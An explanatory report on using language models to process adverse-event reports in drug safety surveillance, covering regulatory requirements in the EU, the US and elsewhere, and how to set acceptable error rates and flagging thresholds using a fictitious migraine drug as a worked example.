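# Reliability requirements for language models used in drug safety surveillance

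## How a side-effect report is processed and where language models are used

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harms from medicines. This is the World Health Organization's definition, as given in *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) rulebook for companies and regulators in the European Union. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) gives the usual reason for this work. Clinical trials enrol limited numbers of patients for a limited time, so rare or delayed harms may be discovered only once a drug is in wide use. A reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 will most likely not occur in a trial of 3,000 people.

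After approval, regulators depend on doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients to report suspected side effects. Each account becomes a case report (officially an individual case safety report, or ICSR) once somebody puts it into a standard form. Many accounts go first to the marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell the medicine and legally responsible for its safety reporting. Much of the work of turning accounts into case reports is reading free text and filling in fields. Companies, regulators and academic groups are now trying out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on many of the steps.

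### How many reports arrive

The main US database is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began merging into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) in March 2026. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, report that FAERS received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011. FDA's public dashboard showed 2,081,379 reports for 2025 and 1,198,411 for 2014 when Lakhan exported the counts on 11 March 2026, the day the dashboard opened. Late reports will probably raise the 2025 count. The roughly 6 million reports a year that FDA cited at the launch of AEMS also include reports on medical devices, food, tobacco and other products.

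EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives a European total of 1,765,581 reports in 2025 on medicines already on the market. These concern about 1.13 million individual cases, since one case can produce an initial report and several follow-ups. Adding the American and European totals would be a mistake because the same patient can appear in both. Almost a third of all FAERS reports come from outside the United States, and close to two thirds of Europe's 2025 reports came from outside the European Economic Area (EEA).

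### From inbox to valid case

In an invented example, a hospital nurse sends an email on Monday 1 June 2026 to the customer address of a company that recently began selling Velmarin, a fictitious migraine tablet. The subject line is "Returning unopened packs". She asks how the ward can return two boxes and says the patient, a 58-year-old woman, will not need them because she went into liver failure on Friday after five weeks on the drug. The patient is now in intensive care, and her doctors fear for her life. She had also been taking paracetamol for her headaches. The nurse signs with her name and a ward telephone number.

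*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and academics, divides the handling of such a message into collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and transmission to other safety databases. Before these steps can begin, a person or program has to recognise that an email about returning boxes is also a safety report.

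The test for a valid report is international. It stands in EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European edition of a text that regulators agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). A report needs four things:

- at least one adverse event, meaning any harmful occurrence after a patient takes a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it (certain other observations, such as an overdose, can also qualify under local rules);
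- at least one suspect medicine;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter.

A patient counts as "identifiable" if the report establishes that a particular patient exists. An age or a sex is enough, but a reference to "a few patients" or a social media username alone is not. The nurse's email contains all four required elements. She does not state outright that Velmarin caused the liver failure, but regulators treat any volunteered report as implying a suspicion. If she had left out an element, the company would have had to ask for it.

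The revised guideline behind these rules, ICH E2D(R1), took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, and EMA gave companies until 18 September to adapt (*EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline*, 2026). FDA issued the same guideline in final form in March as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). Where the international text defers to regional requirements, the EU still applies GVP Module VI, whose second revision dates from 2017. According to EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page, the modules that the new guideline affects are still awaiting revision.

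Researchers have tested language models on this first sorting. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word fragment is, given the preceding text, and writes an answer one fragment at a time. To classify the email, an engineer puts it in an instruction with the permitted labels, such as "safety report" and "other", and uses the label the model produces. To extract information, the engineer lists the fields of a form in the instruction, and the model writes a value for each. The output is a likely continuation of the text the model received, and the procedure itself does not check it against the email. The nurse gave no exact date for the first tablet, so the model should leave that field empty, but it may write a plausible date instead.

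### Triage: serious, unexpected, urgent

Triage is the sorting of incoming reports by whether they are valid, serious and urgent. "Serious" is a legal category here and differs from "severe" in ordinary speech. Under the ICH guideline an adverse event is serious if it

- results in death;
- is life-threatening, in the sense that the patient was at risk of dying at the time (an event that might have killed in a worse form does not count);
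- requires admission to hospital or prolongs a stay;
- results in persistent or significant disability;
- is a birth defect;
- is otherwise medically important, such as convulsions that a doctor treats without admitting the patient.

The last criterion requires medical judgement, so a list of keywords cannot determine whether a report meets it. The nurse's patient is an easier case because she is in hospital and at risk of dying.

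An event is "unexpected" if the product's official labelling does not include it, or mentions only something similar that differs in nature, severity or specificity. Suppose Velmarin's label warns of raised liver enzymes, a laboratory finding that often causes no symptoms. Liver failure would count as unexpected because it is far more severe. A reaction that is on the label becomes unexpected if the patient dies of it, unless the label mentions deaths. When in doubt, the company must treat the event as unexpected.

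Lopez and colleagues built a software component that checks whether a reported event is related to the adverse events on a drug's label. It first searches a list of those events for an exact match. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the reported event is medically related to anything on the list. This check is reasonable for their purpose, which is judging whether a drug caused an event. But a company that reused the component to sort reports for submission would misclassify the nurse's email, because liver failure is plainly related to the raised liver enzymes on the label but still counts as unexpected.

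The deadline for reporting a side effect depends on whether it is serious and, in the US, whether it is unexpected. Under US federal regulations, companies have 15 calendar days from initial receipt to report events that are both serious and unexpected. The EU applies the 15-day limit to all serious suspected reactions and allows 90 days for non-serious ones.

| Type of event | EU deadline | US deadline |
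|---|---|---|
| Serious and unexpected | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, already on the label | 15 days | Slower periodic reporting |
| Non-serious | 90 days, for cases within the EEA | Slower periodic reporting |

The deadline is counted from "day zero", the day when anyone working for the company, including outside contractors, has enough information to see that the four elements are present. For the nurse's email that is 1 June, so the report is due by 16 June in both Europe and the United States. A wrong label at triage can therefore do damage even when the report stays in the system. If a model marks the case as non-serious, the company may leave it in the 90-day queue, and staff will give it low priority for follow-up because serious and unexpected cases are supposed to come first.

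### Data entry, coding and medical assessment

A case processor now enters the patient, drug, dose, dates, event and outcome from the email into the standard form. The processor records the event in the nurse's own words, adds no inferences, and writes a narrative of the medical events in the order they happened to the patient. CIOMS examines the use of a language model to extract these data as one of its use cases. Two others cover translation, which would be needed if the nurse had written in Finnish, and the search for duplicates. Duplicates are common. The liver specialist, for example, may report the same patient to the regulator, and two copies of one case can make a harm look more frequent than it is.

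The processor also codes the event in MedDRA, the standard medical dictionary of adverse events. The dictionary is large, and many of its terms are similar in meaning. In one FAERS extract of 55,177 cases, Lopez and colleagues counted 9,168 distinct terms at the level analysts normally use. "Acute hepatic failure" would fit the nurse's patient. "Liver disorder" would also be true, but it would leave her out of any later count of liver failures. Developers are trying language models on this step too. If a model picks the vaguer term, the error is hard to spot because the entry looks sensible when a reviewer reads it on its own.

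During quality review, a second person compares the form with the original email. A medically trained assessor then considers whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the timing fits and what else could explain the event. In this case, the obvious alternative explanation is paracetamol, which can cause liver failure in overdose. The assessor would call the ward to ask how much paracetamol the woman took and whether the doctors have tested her for viral hepatitis. If the answers are medically relevant, a new reporting clock starts for the follow-up report.

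Researchers are also testing language models for causality assessment, which is judging how likely it is that the medicine caused the event. Lopez and colleagues used four model-driven components to gather literature, label information and clinical reasoning for the Naranjo scale, a standard ten-question score. A human assessor then used that material to assign the scores.

### Submission and signal detection

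The company sends the finished case to the regulators electronically. FDA has notified companies that these transmissions must use the international data format E2B(R3) from 1 October 2026; the nurse's report is due in June, before that date. The case joins millions of others, which analysts search for signals. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm that deserves investigation. Analysts read individual cases and series of cases, and they use statistics to find drug and event pairs that appear more often than expected from the rest of the database. In 2025 the European system generated 14,555 such statistical outputs covering 2,799 substances. EMA's staff examined 1,201 potential signals for the medicines they monitor. The agency's safety committee, which also takes signals from national authorities, assessed 60 that year, and 26 of those led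 to a recommendation to change the product information.

Statistical screening of this kind has been routine for decades and needs no language model. CIOMS describes newer tools used alongside it, in which a language model turns an analyst's question into a database query or generative AI summarises a large store of safety documents. All of them work only with cases that have passed the earlier steps.

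### Counting a model's errors

In a hypothetical quarter, the company's mailbox receives 10,000 messages, 100 of which describe a serious adverse event. A model flags 300 of the messages for a case processor to open.

| | Serious event | No serious event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of target cases that the system finds, here 90 of 100 (90%). Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged reports that are target cases, here 90 of 300 (30%). Prevalence is the share of all incoming reports that are target cases, here 100 of 10,000 (1%). Accuracy is the share of all reports that the model sorts correctly, here 97.8%, although a program that flagged nothing would score 99%.

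Prevalence depends on where in the process the model is used and what it is used to detect. Serious cases are common among finished reports. About 63% of all reports in FAERS describe a serious event or a death, as do roughly three quarters of the European reports for 2025. Serious cases may well be rare among the messages in a general mailbox, and a serious harm that nobody has yet linked to the drug can be rare at every step.

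False alarms are also easier to detect than missed messages. A case processor opens each of the 210 false alarms, finds a question about packaging and closes it. This takes a few minutes, and the company can calculate the model's precision from these corrections without extra work. The 10 missed messages are among 9,700 that nobody has a reason to reopen.

Suppose the nurse's email is one of the ten missed cases because of its subject line, and an automatic reply goes out with a returns label. Without a case number, no reviewer checks the entry and no physician asks about the paracetamol. The deadline passes without a reminder, and the count of liver failures recorded for Velmarin is one too low. The specialist may report the patient separately, or the nurse may write again, but the company cannot rely on that to measure recall. It would have to reread messages that the model had set aside.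 If a reviewer drew 500 of the 9,700 at random, the chance of finding none of the ten missed cases would be about 59%.

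## What regulators require when case processing is automated

If nobody at the company opens the nurse's email, the company misses a legal deadline. As the marketing authorisation holder, it owes the report whether an employee or a language model closed the message. Since 2024, regulators and expert groups have issued several texts on AI in medicines work, which differ greatly in legal force. Legislation binds companies. Regulatory guidance describes how an authority expects companies to comply, but a company may usually justify a different route. Expert consensus has no legal force, although inspectors may draw on it and later guidance may be based on it.

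### Duties that apply whatever tool a company uses

Directive 2001/83/EC and Regulation 726/2004 set out the EU's pharmacovigilance duties, and Implementing Regulation 520/2012 gives the practical detail. The implementing regulation requires companies to have procedures that ensure they submit accurate and verifiable data on side effects within the time limits. If a language model invented a start date that was missing from a nurse's email, the entry would not be verifiable even if the date happened to be right, because nobody could trace it back to the email.

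The same regulation requires the company to keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, a standing description of its safety system that inspectors can request. The file must describe the computerised systems that receive, record and report safety information, and include an assessment of their fitness for purpose. A language model that sorts the mailbox is part of such a system, so a company that cannot produce an assessment of the model falls short of rules from 2012, regardless of any rules specific to AI. EU law also requires a named qualified person to take responsibility for the safety system, and a contract with a software supplier does not transfer the company's responsibility to the supplier.

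GVP, the EMA rulebook, uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for guidance on how to meet them. Its first module sets out a quality cycle in which the company plans its safety tasks, carries them out as planned, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. For the Velmarin mailbox, this would mean a written procedure for the model, staff who know its limits, regular checks of its decisions and a record of what the company did about the errors. In November 2025, the EMA told industry that the pending revision of Module VI would be open to public comment (EMA, 2025).

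In the United States, a federal regulation (21 CFR 314.80) requires a company to promptly review all information on side effects it receives from any source. The company must also have written procedures for surveillance, receipt, evaluation and reporting, and keep its records for ten years. The regulation does not mention language models and has no exemption for messages that a program classified as irrelevant.

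A case from manufacturing shows that FDA can act against the misuse of AI without an AI-specific rule. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), a trade-press commentary on good manufacturing practice (GMP), an FDA warning letter of April 2026 included a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI. The manufacturer had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. FDA cited a long-standing regulation on that unit's duties.

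Regulators do measure one aspect of case processing, its punctuality. EMA told the same meeting that since September 2025 the European database has automatically sent companies a monthly report on whether the previous month's submissions met the reporting deadlines. A late report on the nurse's patient would count against the company, but one it never sent would not appear. A good compliance score is therefore not evidence that the model finds the cases it should.

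### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding and deals specifically with AI. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and cover accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product under certain EU product laws. These include the regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Life Sciences and Healthcare* points out, but not the general legislation on medicines. A system can also be high-risk because it has a use the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the triage of patients in emergency care.

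Sorting case reports is not one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The Act uses "triage" to mean sorting patients, not reports. On an ordinary reading, then, a tool that reads, codes and sorts case reports is not high-risk. That could change if the company extended the tool to advise doctors on treating individual patients, because the software might then be a medical device. In 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on the high-risk category, open for comment until 23 July. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the guidelines add no new obligations and use concrete examples to show how regulators will probably apply the existing rules.

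Some lighter duties apply outside the high-risk category. From 2 August 2026, if the company replaces its customer address with a chatbot, it must make clear to the nurse that she is dealing with a machine. The Act's AI literacy provision, on training staff who use AI, took effect in February 2025.

The EU AI Act as adopted set the start dates for its high-risk requirements at 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For ordinary case processing, whether a tool is classified as high-risk matters more than the dates, but a company whose tool might be high-risk should confirm them in the current consolidated text.

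### The CIOMS report: expert consensus

The most detailed text on AI in pharmacovigilance comes from CIOMS, which cannot make rules. CIOMS is a non-governmental organisation that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949, according to a talk by Durand (2025), *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*. Its fourteenth working group on drug safety first met in May 2022 and published its report on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page. Before publication, a draft was open for public comment for nearly six weeks.

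Regulators' staff helped write the report, but under its disclaimer the authors alone are responsible for its views, so a company cannot present it to an inspector as the position of EMA or FDA. The report may still influence what inspectors look for. In notes from a February 2026 meeting with industry, EMA (2026) called it an important foundation for future regulatory guidance.

The group expected detailed prescriptions to go out of date quickly, so it settled on seven principles:

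- **Risk-based approach:** the company matches its controls to the harm that an error could cause.
- **Human oversight:** people supervise the system to a degree that fits the risk.
- **Validity and robustness:** tests under realistic conditions show acceptable performance for the intended task.
- **Transparency:** the company discloses when and how it uses AI, and how well the system performed in tests.
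- **Data privacy:** the company protects patients' information, including against the risk that a language model helps to re-identify someone.
- **Fairness and equity:** performance holds up across the groups of patients who take the medicine.
- **Governance and accountability:** named people have defined responsibilities for the system.

The risk-based approach governs the other six CIOMS principles. CIOMS bases the level of risk on whether a wrong decision could seriously harm people and whether the system works unchecked or together with a person. A model that closes messages without anyone reading them is high risk on both factors. A model that suggests a MedDRA term to a case processor is lower risk on the second, because the case processor picks the term.

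This assessment determines how much human oversight is needed, so a company that omits oversight must justify the omission by the assessment, not by the staff time saved. When it set up the project, CIOMS warned that automation driven only by efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add, and with it the system's particular strength, collecting the data needed to judge causality in a single case. The report distinguishes several forms of oversight, from a person who can intervene in every decision to people who monitor a system that decides alone.

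The report lists matters for a company to address and provides a vocabulary for doing so, but it is limited as a standard because its principles don't specify how well the company must address them. Two companies with the same tool could have very different controls and both cite the principle that controls should be "commensurate" with risk.

### FDA's draft credibility framework

FDA has gone further than CIOMS in turning "risk-based" into a procedure. In January 2025 it issued a draft guidance for makers of medicines, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Drapeau compared it with the European approach, and even final FDA guidance does not bind companies. It covers AI that produces information for decisions on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including after approval, and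 mentions processing post-marketing side-effect reports as one such use. It excludes drug discovery, and it also excludes purely operational uses, such as allocating staff, that do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

The procedure has seven steps. The first three determine how much evidence the company needs:

1. **Define the question of interest**, meaning the specific question or decision that the model is to help with. For the Velmarin mailbox it could be: "Does this message describe a serious adverse event?"
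2. **Define the context of use**, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will inform the decision. "The model reads customer emails in English, and staff open only those it flags" is a context of use. "The model supports pharmacovigilance" is too vague to assess.
3. **Assess the model risk.** This combines *model influence*, which is how much weight the model's output has relative to other evidence, with *decision consequence*, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

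In the remaining steps, the company writes a plan to establish that the model's output is credible for that use, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate. If the model falls short, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or give up the proposed use.

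The FDA illustrates model risk with two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without inpatient monitoring. The model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill volume of vials on a production line. A wrong volume could harm patients, but the manufacturer also tests samples from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium.

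The same reasoning leads to different ratings for different uses of one model at Velmarin's manufacturer. The ratings below are based on the framework but do not come from FDA.

| What the model does | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the messages it does not flag, and nobody reads them | High | High | High |
| Sets the reading order, and staff read every message the same day | Low | High | Medium |
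| Drafts the case narrative, and a processor checks each statement against the email | Low | Moderate | Low to medium |

The same model, with the same recall, could appear in both rows, but the risk would differ because a missed email loses the whole case in the first row and only a few hours in the second. Drapeau makes the general point that FDA would have companies establish credibility for a context, whereas traditional practice validates a system. A supplier's certificate that a product is "validated for pharmacovigilance" can't be used to answer any of the framework's questions, since the supplier does not know who will read the messages that the product sets aside.

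Users of the table can misjudge both decision consequence and influence. The consequence rating has to reflect the patient in intensive care, even though most messages in the mailbox concern packaging or deliveries and misfiling them harms nobody. The influence rating should be based on what processors actually do. If those in the third row accept the draft narrative without opening the email, the model's influence is high, whatever the written procedure requires.

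In 2024, FDA set up the Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, through which companies can meet FDA staff to discuss AI and other new technology in pharmacovigilance. The draft guidance lists the programme among the ways to approach the agency. FDA uses the meetings to exchange information and does not approve triage models through them. A company that has presented its model there remains fully responsible for missed reports.

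### EMA's position and what industry has requested

EMA's main statement so far is its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle. According to EMA's *Artificial intelligence* page, the paper reflects the agency's current experience in an evolving field. Its short passage on pharmacovigilance allows a more flexible approach than in other areas, including models that keep learning from new data as they classify reports or score their severity. The company must validate the model, monitor and document its performance, and include it in its pharmacovigilance system. Although the paper is not binding, this last requirement brings the model under the quality duties in GVP and the implementing regulation, which is binding.

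In January 2026 EMA and FDA jointly published ten guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development, which also cover safety monitoring after approval. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based assessment of performance and management of the model throughout its life. The principles overlap considerably with FDA's draft and with CIOMS, so a company operating in both markets need not build two incompatible sets of documents. The agencies are also preparing a common glossary. EMA and FDA's *Guiding principles for the EMA* (2026), a separate document with a similar name, sets ground rules for regular calls between the two agencies on AI in pharmacovigilance and imposes no requirements on companies.

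EMA (2026) told industry in June that its more specific guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance will be a set of questions and answers, so that the agency can add to it as new cases arise. The agency had launched a stakeholder survey in May and expected to open a public consultation on the draft in spring 2027. Industry wanted the guidance to prioritise validation and performance monitoring, human oversight, transparency and governance, and what inspectors will expect to see. Until the guidance is final, companies deploying a model in Europe have to justify their choices using the reflection paper and the general duties.

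At the February meeting, industry associations had asked for practical guidance beyond high-level principles. They wanted templates, checklists or examples of the evidence, validation and documentation that regulators would accept. They also wanted a clear distinction between high-risk and low-risk uses, and clarity on generative AI. The regulators had no position yet on these points. According to EMA, they cautioned that companies are responsible for compliance, that many issues depend on context and that "very detailed rules may not be feasible".

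This is a sound argument against a single accuracy figure for all tools, because the meaning of 90% recall depends on whether staff reread the rejected messages. It is a weaker argument against worked examples, which can include their context. FDA's vial and trial cases fit on a page and show companies how to reason without setting a number.

EMA reported that by November 2025 it was itself developing or testing AI tools to screen medical literature for case reports, extract data on side effects and help assess individual cases. By February 2026, the European network's list of emerging uses included the triage of serious reports. Companies at the November meeting described tools that extract data from safety reports with high accuracy, but people reviewed every output before final processing, so these tools are not a precedent for a model that closes messages without human review.

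EMA's autumn meetings did not change the rules for case processing. *Europe seeks common ground on AI in drug regulation*, published by ICT&health, describes the meetings as a forum rather than a source of new binding requirements. It reports that the October session with industry covered innovation, data compatibility and international cooperation. EMA scheduled a wider forum on AI and data for 12 and 13 November, partly to discuss the changing EU regulatory landscape.

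A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would require EMA to produce AI guidance for several areas, including the monitoring of medicines after authorisation. In June, industry asked what legal status the questions and answers would have under the Act. The regulators replied that the questions and answers will contribute to the guidance the Act calls for, which leaves open whether companies would have to follow them.

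### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) favours an international framework for AI in pharmacovigilance over separate British guidance, according to the headline of Pink Sheet's *MHRA Backs Global AI Framework For Pharmacovigilance Over UK-Specific Guidance*. The agency's strategy to 2030, published on 14 October 2026, mostly concerns its own work. Marshall (2026), in *Regulator to use AI for earlier safety signals and overhaul patient information*, reports plans to use AI to identify possible safety issues earlier and to simplify the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report side effects. Companies' binding duties are still those in the Human Medicines Regulations 2012.

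Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) and Health Canada attend the EMA–FDA calls on AI in pharmacovigilance as observers. Their attendance suggests convergence with the European and American texts, but it does not establish a Japanese standard for automated case processing. Nor can a company infer from it that PMDA would accept a model that satisfied EMA.

### The stricter draft for manufacturing

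The clearest rule on language models in European medicines regulation is in a draft on manufacturing, Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. According to the European Commission's consultation page, EMA's inspectors' group wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of inspectorates. It covers AI in "critical" applications, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S's *Annex 22* allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, a qualified person must take responsibility for the suitability of the output.

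The annex covers manufacturing, so even in final form it would not apply to Velmarin's mailbox. But if a company borrowed the annex's definition of "critical", a model that closes possible safety reports that no one has read would clearly meet it. In the reflection paper, EMA is open to models that keep learning while they sort side-effect reports, whereas its inspectors would bar such models from critical decisions about a production line.

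There are two reasons to treat manufacturing and case processing differently. First, many manufacturing tasks involve images or measurements, which conventional fixed models handle well, while case reports arrive as free text in many languages, the material that language models handle best. Second, a defective batch goes straight to patients, while a missed report weakens one of several sources of evidence about a drug. Both reasons are weak when the missed report is the first sign of a fatal reaction.

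Requiring identical outputs also offers limited protection, because a program that always gives the same answer can miss the nurse's email every time. Drapeau adds that the industry has always relied on people, whose work varies from day to day, and has controlled that variation through procedures, qualification and monitoring. In his view, the real difficulty with language models is the combination of variable outputs, training data that the user often cannot inspect, and a supplier that may change the model without the user noticing.

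EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop page reports support for allowing generative AI. On 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency gathered experts to discuss whether guardrails (automatic checks that block or flag a model's output) could make such use acceptable. Its questions to them included how reliably guardrails catch fabricated data and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. EMA's inspectors planned to deliver a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 11 August, Drapeau found no final version in the EU's published rules, so the exclusion of July 2025 remained the draft position.

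The annex's most useful rule for a safety department covers acceptance criteria, the results that a model must reach before use. A company sets these before testing and may set different ones for different subgroups, but they must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. If the staff who used to read Velmarin's mailbox found 94 of every 100 serious cases, a model that finds 90 would fall below this minimum, but it would meet the minimum if the staff had found 85.

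Drapeau points out that this rule is hard to apply in practice because most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The company would first have to measure its own staff's recall, with the same laborious rereading of closed messages that it needs for the model.

### No text sets a numerical accuracy threshold

None of these documents contains a minimum recall, precision or accuracy for a system that processes case reports.

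| Text | Status | What it requires of performance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Implementing Regulation 520/2012 | Binding | Accurate and verifiable data, submitted on time |
| US 21 CFR 314.80 | Binding | Prompt review of all side-effect information received |
| EU AI Act | Binding | An appropriate level of accuracy, for high-risk systems only |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Draft, non-binding | Evidence in proportion to model risk |
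| EMA reflection paper, 2024 | Non-binding | Validation, monitoring and documentation by the company |
| EMA–FDA principles, 2026 | Non-binding | Risk-based assessment of performance |
| CIOMS report, 2025 | Expert consensus | Acceptable levels for the task, defined in advance |
| Draft Annex 22 (PIC/S) | Draft, manufacturing only | At least the performance of the process replaced |

No regulatory accuracy standard exists for automated case processing, so a supplier's claim that its tool meets one is false. A company also cannot defend a missed case of liver failure by saying that its model exceeded an official figure. It has to choose its own figure, write down the reasons before testing, and be ready to explain to an inspector why that many missed cases was acceptable for that use.

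## How to decide what error rate is acceptable

A company needs more than one acceptable error rate, because different errors can cause very different amounts of harm even when they are equally frequent. Suppose the nurse had added her patient's weight to the email about Velmarin, and the language model made one of three mistakes. It could enter 26 kg instead of 62 kg, mark the case as non-serious, or close the email as a question about returns. Each counts as one error in an accuracy score. The wrong weight would probably change nothing for an adult on a standard tablet, though it could mislead an assessor if the patient were a child whose dose depended on weight. A reviewer can also correct the weight from the email. Marking the case as non-serious delays it, and closing the email means the case is lost.

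CIOMS asks companies to weigh how likely an error is, how easy it is to detect and what effect it would have. In its example, software that searches a very large database for duplicate reports will miss some, with little or no effect on patients. Late detection of a very serious signal in a very widely used medicine is very rare but can be a public health disaster. A company would reach the same distinction if it applied FDA's paired criteria, model influence and decision consequence, field by field.

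### From a yearly count to a percentage

A company can set an acceptable error rate by deciding how many errors of each kind it could defend in a year, then dividing by the number of cases in which that error could occur. Suppose a company receives 100,000 reports a year, of which 20,000 are serious. A model with 98% recall for serious reports would miss 400 of them, more than one a day. If the company decides it could defend no more than 20 misses, it needs 99.9% recall.

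| Error | Cases at risk per year | Errors accepted per year | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient weight | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Non-serious report marked as serious | 80,000 | 8,000 | 10% |
| Serious report marked as non-serious | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Serious report closed unread | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% |

The seriousness flag has separate error limits for false positives and false negatives because marking a mild rash as serious only wastes an assessor's time, while marking liver failure as non-serious delays an urgent report.

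These limits apply to the whole process, including any checks after the model. A model with 98% recall could still meet the 0.1% limit if later checks caught 380 of its 400 misses. Without those checks, its miss rate would be 20 times the limit. Meeting a limit as low as 0.01% is also very hard to prove by testing, which is a reason not to let a model close reports alone.

Fields that hold a list, such as the adverse events in a narrative, need separate limits for omissions and for false entries. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek language model extracted adverse events with 95.1% accuracy, and that its most common error was omitting events. Omissions are the worse error in a case report because a reviewer who reads only the finished form can't tell that an event is missing.

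### Setting the threshold from costs

A model can often give each message a score instead of a label, and the company then chooses the score above which a person opens the message. CIOMS advises companies to choose it by weighing the consequences of the two kinds of error against each other, and cites Charles Elkan's 2001 paper on cost-sensitive learning. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) likewise argue in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that targets based on these consequences align a model's performance with its practical value.

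The rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a message describes a serious event, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If staff open the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If they leave it closed, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Opening it is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

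p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, staff should open any message with more than a 1/201 (about 0.5%) probability of describing a serious event. That includes a message that is 99% likely to be harmless. In the Velmarin mailbox, 1% of messages describe a serious event, so staff should open a message unless evidence in it lowers that probability by roughly half.

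The ratio of 200 is an example, and a company can test its own ratio by converting it into working time. If a false alarm takes three minutes to read and dismiss, a ratio of 200 means the company would spend ten hours reading false alarms to find one more serious case. A safety physician may well find ten hours too little for a newly launched drug. At a ratio of 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.05% and the reading time rises to 100 hours. The company can also vary the ratio by product, setting it higher for Velmarin than for a tablet that doctors have prescribed for 40 years.

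Common summary scores also weigh misses against false alarms, but nobody at the company has chosen the weights. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treats those two measures as equally important. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) points out that F1, balanced accuracy and a related score contain trade-offs that depend on how common the event is. Balanced accuracy, the simplest example, averages the recall for serious messages and the share of other messages that the model correctly leaves closed. One miss therefore lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms when 1% of messages are serious, but only as much as four when 20% are.

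The company can see the practical effect by comparing two settings of the same model on the 10,000 messages from the earlier example. The lower threshold in the second column is also hypothetical.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious messages found | 90 | 97 |
| Serious messages missed | 10 | 3 |
| False alarms | 210 | 1,000 |
| F1 score | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Total cost, in false alarms, if a miss costs 200 | 2,210 | 1,600 |

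A team that tuned the model for F1 would choose the higher threshold and lose seven more serious cases each quarter.

The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, so that about one in 200 messages with a score of 0.5% is serious. A language model's stated confidence may not be accurate in this way. If it is not, the company can calculate the total cost at several cut-offs on test messages and choose the one with the lowest total. This method requires only that serious messages tend to score higher than harmless ones.

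A model isn't necessarily good enough just because it uses the cut-off with the lowest cost. At the lower threshold, 8,903 messages go unread, three of which are serious. Reading them all would mean going through nearly 3,000 non-serious messages for each serious one found. A company that considers missing a serious case worse than that extra reading should have people read every message and use the model only to set the order.

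### How misses delay a signal

The consequences of missing a case report are hard to estimate, partly because each report both informs the regulator about one patient and adds to the count that may reveal a new harm. In a simplified hypothetical example, doctors report a new reaction to Velmarin six times a year at random intervals, and the company starts a review after recording the third report. Reports arrive two months apart on average, so the mean wait for a review is six months.

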